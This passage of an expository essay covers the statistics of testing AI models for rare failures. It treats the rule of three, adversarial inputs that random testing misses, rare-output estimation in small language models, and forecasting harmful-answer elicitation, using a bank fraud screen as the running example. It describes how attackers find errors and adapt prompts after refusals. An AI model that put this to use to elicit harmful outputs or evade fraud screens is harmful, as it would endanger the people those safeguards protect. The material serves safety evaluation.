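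The 95% describes the test and is not the probability that this particular network meets the bound. A network with an error rate above 1.5 in 10 million would pass such a test less than one time in 20. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer to calculate the chance of future success directly. If the tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees *n* cases without a failure, the chance that the next *k* cases also contain none is:

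*n* / (*n* + *k*)

After 20 million clean cases, there is an even chance that the next 20 million will contain an error.

The rule of three bounds the average error rate over all cases, so it gives a much weaker bound for rare ones. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is of a certain kind. A random test of 20 million payments will include about 2,000 of these, and if the model gets them all right, its error rate on that kind is below 1.5 in 1,000. If the kind makes up only one payment in 10 million, the test will contain two on average, and there is a 14% chance that it will contain none, in which case the model could get every payment of that kind wrong and still pass.

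### Why the bound lapses when someone chooses the inputs

The rule of three assumes that future cases come from the same distribution *p* as the test cases. If the distribution changes but no case becomes more than *c* times as likely as before, the new error rate is at most *c* × 3/*n*. For example, if Christmas shopping makes some payments up to ten times as common, the bound from 20 million error-free trials rises from 1.5 in 10 million to 1.5 in a million.

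An attacker who repeatedly sends the same payment can make that payment billions of times as likely as it was under *p*. The bound then exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. In the sphere task, a gradient search found errors that testing on the 20 million random points had missed.

A tester might hope to find such errors by adding random noise to each test case. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how unlikely this is to work. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at a distance *d* from an input with *m* values. If the tester picks random points within a distance *R* of the input, each one lands beyond the boundary with a probability of at most:

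½ × (1 − *d*²/*R*²)^(*m*/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image, *m* is 3,072. The probability is below 10⁻¹⁹¹ if the noise can reach twice as far as the nearest error, and about 1 in 10 million if it can reach ten times as far.

Sutton and colleagues then tested real networks. They attacked each image with a gradient method. Where the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to 2, 5 or 10 times the size of the attack. For the first three datasets in the table, each network chose between two classes, and the figures are medians over several networks. The last two columns give the share of attackable images on which at least one of the 2,000 random changes caused an error.

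| Test images | Attack succeeded | Random changes up to 5 times as large | Random changes up to 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | not tested | 2.5% |

The random changes caused errors far more often than the formula allows, so either the boundaries near many images are not flat or the attack missed closer errors. Even so, 2,000 random changes of up to ten times the size of the attack caused no error on most of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images and nearly all of the vulnerable ImageNet ones.

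Sutton and colleagues go too far when they also take their result as a criticism of certification by random noise. Randomized smoothing guarantees only the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, so it does not have to find the original network's rare errors.

### Ultra-high reliability

Safety engineers encountered the limits of random testing long before deep learning. Regulators wanted some aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure within 30 years. But by their formula, a tester with no prior knowledge would need to see a system run for 10⁹ hours (about 114,000 years) without failure to give it an even chance of running another 10⁹ hours without one.

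Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take to produce one failure in a system allowed to fail once in 10⁹ ten-hour missions. Ten copies running in parallel would take about 114,000 years on average, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

Finding and fixing errors during the test does not help enough. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Engineers remove frequent faults first because they appear early, and the remaining faults take longer and longer to find. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Having many rare faults therefore limits testing in conventional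 software too.

Learned models are often much quicker to test than aircraft. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below one in 10⁹ decisions takes 3 billion trials without an error. A classifier that handles 1,000 images a second would finish these in about five weeks, but the test would need 3 billion fresh images with correct labels. If one label in 1,000 were wrong, a perfect classifier would appear to make 3 million errors, and people would have to check each one.

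Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and made a similar point. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test itself mattered more, such as whether its method for judging answers could be trusted. They also corrected readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what a test can support, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

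### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

A tester with access to the model can sometimes estimate the probability of an error without waiting for it to happen by chance. Wu and Hilton compared ways of doing this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using three small language models with one, two and four layers. In each test, they estimated how often the model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word) when given random text from a specified source.

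To find each token's true probability, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight sources. They then chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, so random sampling was unlikely to produce even one of these tokens.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution *q*, under which the rare output is more common, then corrects for having done so:

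P(rare output) = mean over *q* of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) if *x* produces the output, otherwise 0]

Suppose a model fails whenever an input contains a certain word, which appears in one input in a million. If the tester puts the word in half of 1,000 inputs, the model will fail on about 500. The tester gives each failure a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the average over all 1,000 inputs is about 10⁻⁶, the correct probability. The tester searches for failures as an attacker would, but also accounts for how rare they are in ordinary use.

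If the search finds nothing, the estimate is zero, even if the true probability is higher. Wu and Hilton therefore tried a method that needs no example of the failure. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, just before the model chooses a token, and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token.

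Both methods did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the behaviour was the output of a single token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the failures people worry about usually involve long answers or sequences of actions.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate because the two parts it combines are not really independent. The earlier comparison had adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

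The paper's own method divides a rare event into stages. For example, if an event requires passing six stages, and one in ten of the cases that reach each stage pass it, the event's probability is one in a million. The tester can estimate each one-in-ten chance from a modest sample. This method was often more accurate than recombination when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates equally. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate. Overestimating may be preferable when the event is a catastrophic failure. The models again had at most four layers.

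None of these estimates covers an adaptive attacker, because each is a probability under a distribution the tester specified. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives every possible input some chance. In principle, a failure probability of exactly zero would then mean that no failure exists. But their models had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so under uniform sampling each 20-token string has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. To rule out a single bad string, an estimator would have to distinguish 10⁻⁹⁴ from zero, while the published tests stop at 10⁻⁹.

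### Forecasting from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how a model will behave when it answers far more queries than its developer could test. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses once may produce a harmful answer on another try. They call the probability of that harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. This probability gives the developer information even if every sampled answer was harmless.

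Jones and colleagues forecast the elicitation probabilities of the riskiest queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds. They assume that, for large *n*, −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks as a power of *n*. Suppose −log *Q*(*n*) halves each time *n* grows tenfold. If the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, the forecast is 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000, 1% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10% for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who tested only 100 queries would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

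In practice, they fit a straight line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, using suitable logarithmic scales, and extend it. They tested this with up to 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, mostly on Anthropic models from 2024. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer instead of all possible harmful answers.

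Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 86% for forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

The total risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If the *i*-th query has an elicitation probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

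1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

A million queries with a probability of one in a million each give a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. They say they did not study attackers who adapt their queries to the model. The forecast could apply to an attacker who keeps drawing prompts from a known generator, but an attacker who studies each refusal before writing the next prompt may find one with a high elicitation probability much sooner.

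### Limited tries and fast correction

Because tests cannot exclude usable errors, a system's safety also depends on how much an attacker can gain from one. A bank, for example, can limit how many payments a fraudster can try. If its fraud screen misses one fraudulent payment in 1,000, a fraudster who gets ten independent tries before the bank closes the account has about a 1% chance of success. With 1,000 stolen accounts, the fraudster gets 10,000 tries, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to get. The limit also does little against someone who finds the error on a substitute model and submits a single payment.

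The bank can also shorten the time for which an error remains useful. The fraudster who repeated one successful payment got about 9,000 of 10,000 submissions through because nobody stopped the repetition. Suppose the bank notices after *d* successes and blocks that payment, so the fraudster has to search again. Each round then takes 999 failures on average and brings *d* successes, so the share that gets through is:

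*d* / (999 + *d*)

When *d* is 1,000, about half of the payments get through. When *d* is 50, fewer than 5% do, even though the model's error rate is the same.

The bank can detect repeated fraud by investigating a random sample of the payments that the screen approved. If it investigates 1% of them and always recognises fraud, it will catch a repeated payment after about 100 successes, and about 9% of the fraudster's payments will get through. The sample has to be random because checking only low-confidence cases would miss any fraud that the model approved with high confidence.

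In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) recommend continuous testing during operation and confidential channels for reporting flaws. They say incident response teams need new expertise because these teams traditionally deal with unauthorised access to computers, whereas an attacker can deceive a learned model just by showing it something. The article is a policy commentary and does not test how well these measures work.

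A correction also produces a new model, and the old model's clean test does not automatically apply to it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that apparently the only way to be confident it has not is to run the corrected program for a long time. A bank that corrects its fraud screen every week will therefore never have much random-test evidence about the version in use. Frequent correction is probably worth that loss of evidence for fraud, but where a single error can kill someone, correcting the model afterwards cannot help the victim.

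### Two checks

A second check can stop an error before it does harm, as long as it does not make the same error. For example, a bank might require each payment to pass two fraud screens, each of which misses one fraudulent payment in 1,000.

| Where the two screens make errors | Fraud that passes both |
|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Only on the same difficult 1% of fraudulent payments, where each misses one in ten independently | 1 in 10,000 |
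| On exactly the same payments | 1 in 1,000 |

In the middle row, each screen still misses 1% × 10%, or one in 1,000, overall. Both miss 1% × 10% × 10%, which is 100 times as often as two independent screens would. More generally, if θ(*x*) is the chance that a screen misses payment *x*, and the two screens are equally good and built separately, then:

P(both miss) = mean[θ(*x*)²] = (mean θ)² + Var(θ)

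The variance is zero only if all payments are equally hard. Littlewood and Strigini give differences in difficulty as one reason why separately written programs fail together even when the teams never communicate. Experiments had found that using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions failed independently.

A bank cannot assume that its two fraud screens fail independently and skip testing them together. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one fraudulent payment in a million gets past both screens, it would need to test 3 million random fraudulent payments and find that none got past both. Butler and Finelli argue that, at the reliability required of life-critical systems, no feasible experiment could establish that separate versions of a program fail independently.

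Even if the two screens' errors are independent on ordinary payments, an attacker can search for a payment that fools both and, if one exists, send it repeatedly. Pairing two networks trained on similar data gives especially weak protection, because an attack that fools one often fools the other.

A check that uses different evidence is more promising. If the bank phones the cardholder, the fraudster can't change the cardholder's answer by altering the amount or timing of the payment. The fraudster has to deceive the cardholder or take over the phone number, which requires a separate attack. But extra checks also stop more legitimate payments. If each of two checks wrongly stops 1% of them, together they can stop up to 2%.

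### Human review

A human reviewer can check a model's decisions using different evidence, but only in the cases the reviewer receives. If a bank handles a million payments a day and refers 1% of them, reviewing those 10,000 payments at three minutes each takes 500 hours, or more than 60 people working full days. The bank will want to refer fewer payments, but every reduction leaves more errors without human review.

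Reviewers who see the model's proposed answer may also stop checking carefully. If the model is wrong in one case in 500, a reviewer who accepts every answer will be right 99.8% of the time and will rarely see any sign of a problem. Waltzman and Szayna want to require operators to observe or interact with the system periodically, so that a long run of good results does not give them a false sense of security. They also want operators to have a clear, continuous view of the system's behaviour and a way to override it.

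An override helps only if the operator can see that something is wrong and has time to use it. The driver in McAfee's road-sign test could brake when the car began to accelerate. A doctor who sees a slightly altered scan of a borderline case may have no reason to doubt the model's answer, and a reviewer who sees only the data that misled the model may make the same mistake.

### What standards ask for

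Since nobody can demonstrate very low failure rates by testing, safety standards often prescribe how to build a system instead. IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends stricter practices for more critical software. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accept that good practice is a reasonable way to get good results, but they were astonished that the standard's users still did not agree on what reliability a developer could claim after following it.

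Past successes with the same practices are weaker evidence that a new system will work than they may seem. With no prior knowledge of how often a method works, the estimated chance of success after *n* successes in *n* projects is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successful projects, the estimated chance that the next system will miss its target is still one in 12. This estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when a developer applies a familiar training method to a new kind of decision.

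Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for inputs designed to make a model err. It does not require a proven failure rate or proof that no such input exists, and it sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

Requirements have sometimes become stricter without a matching improvement in the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini compare the protection systems of two British nuclear power stations. Sizewell B's was allowed to fail once in 10⁷ demands, while the one proposed some 20 years later for the UK EPR, a new reactor design, was allowed to fail only once in 10⁹.

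Littlewood and Strigini would prefer regulators to acknowledge when the evidence cannot support the required failure rate. A regulator can then refuse to allow the system or accept a less demanding requirement, at least for the system's early years of operation. Accepting a less demanding requirement is a political decision about acceptable risk, and they want regulators to present it as one instead of overstating the technical evidence to justify it.
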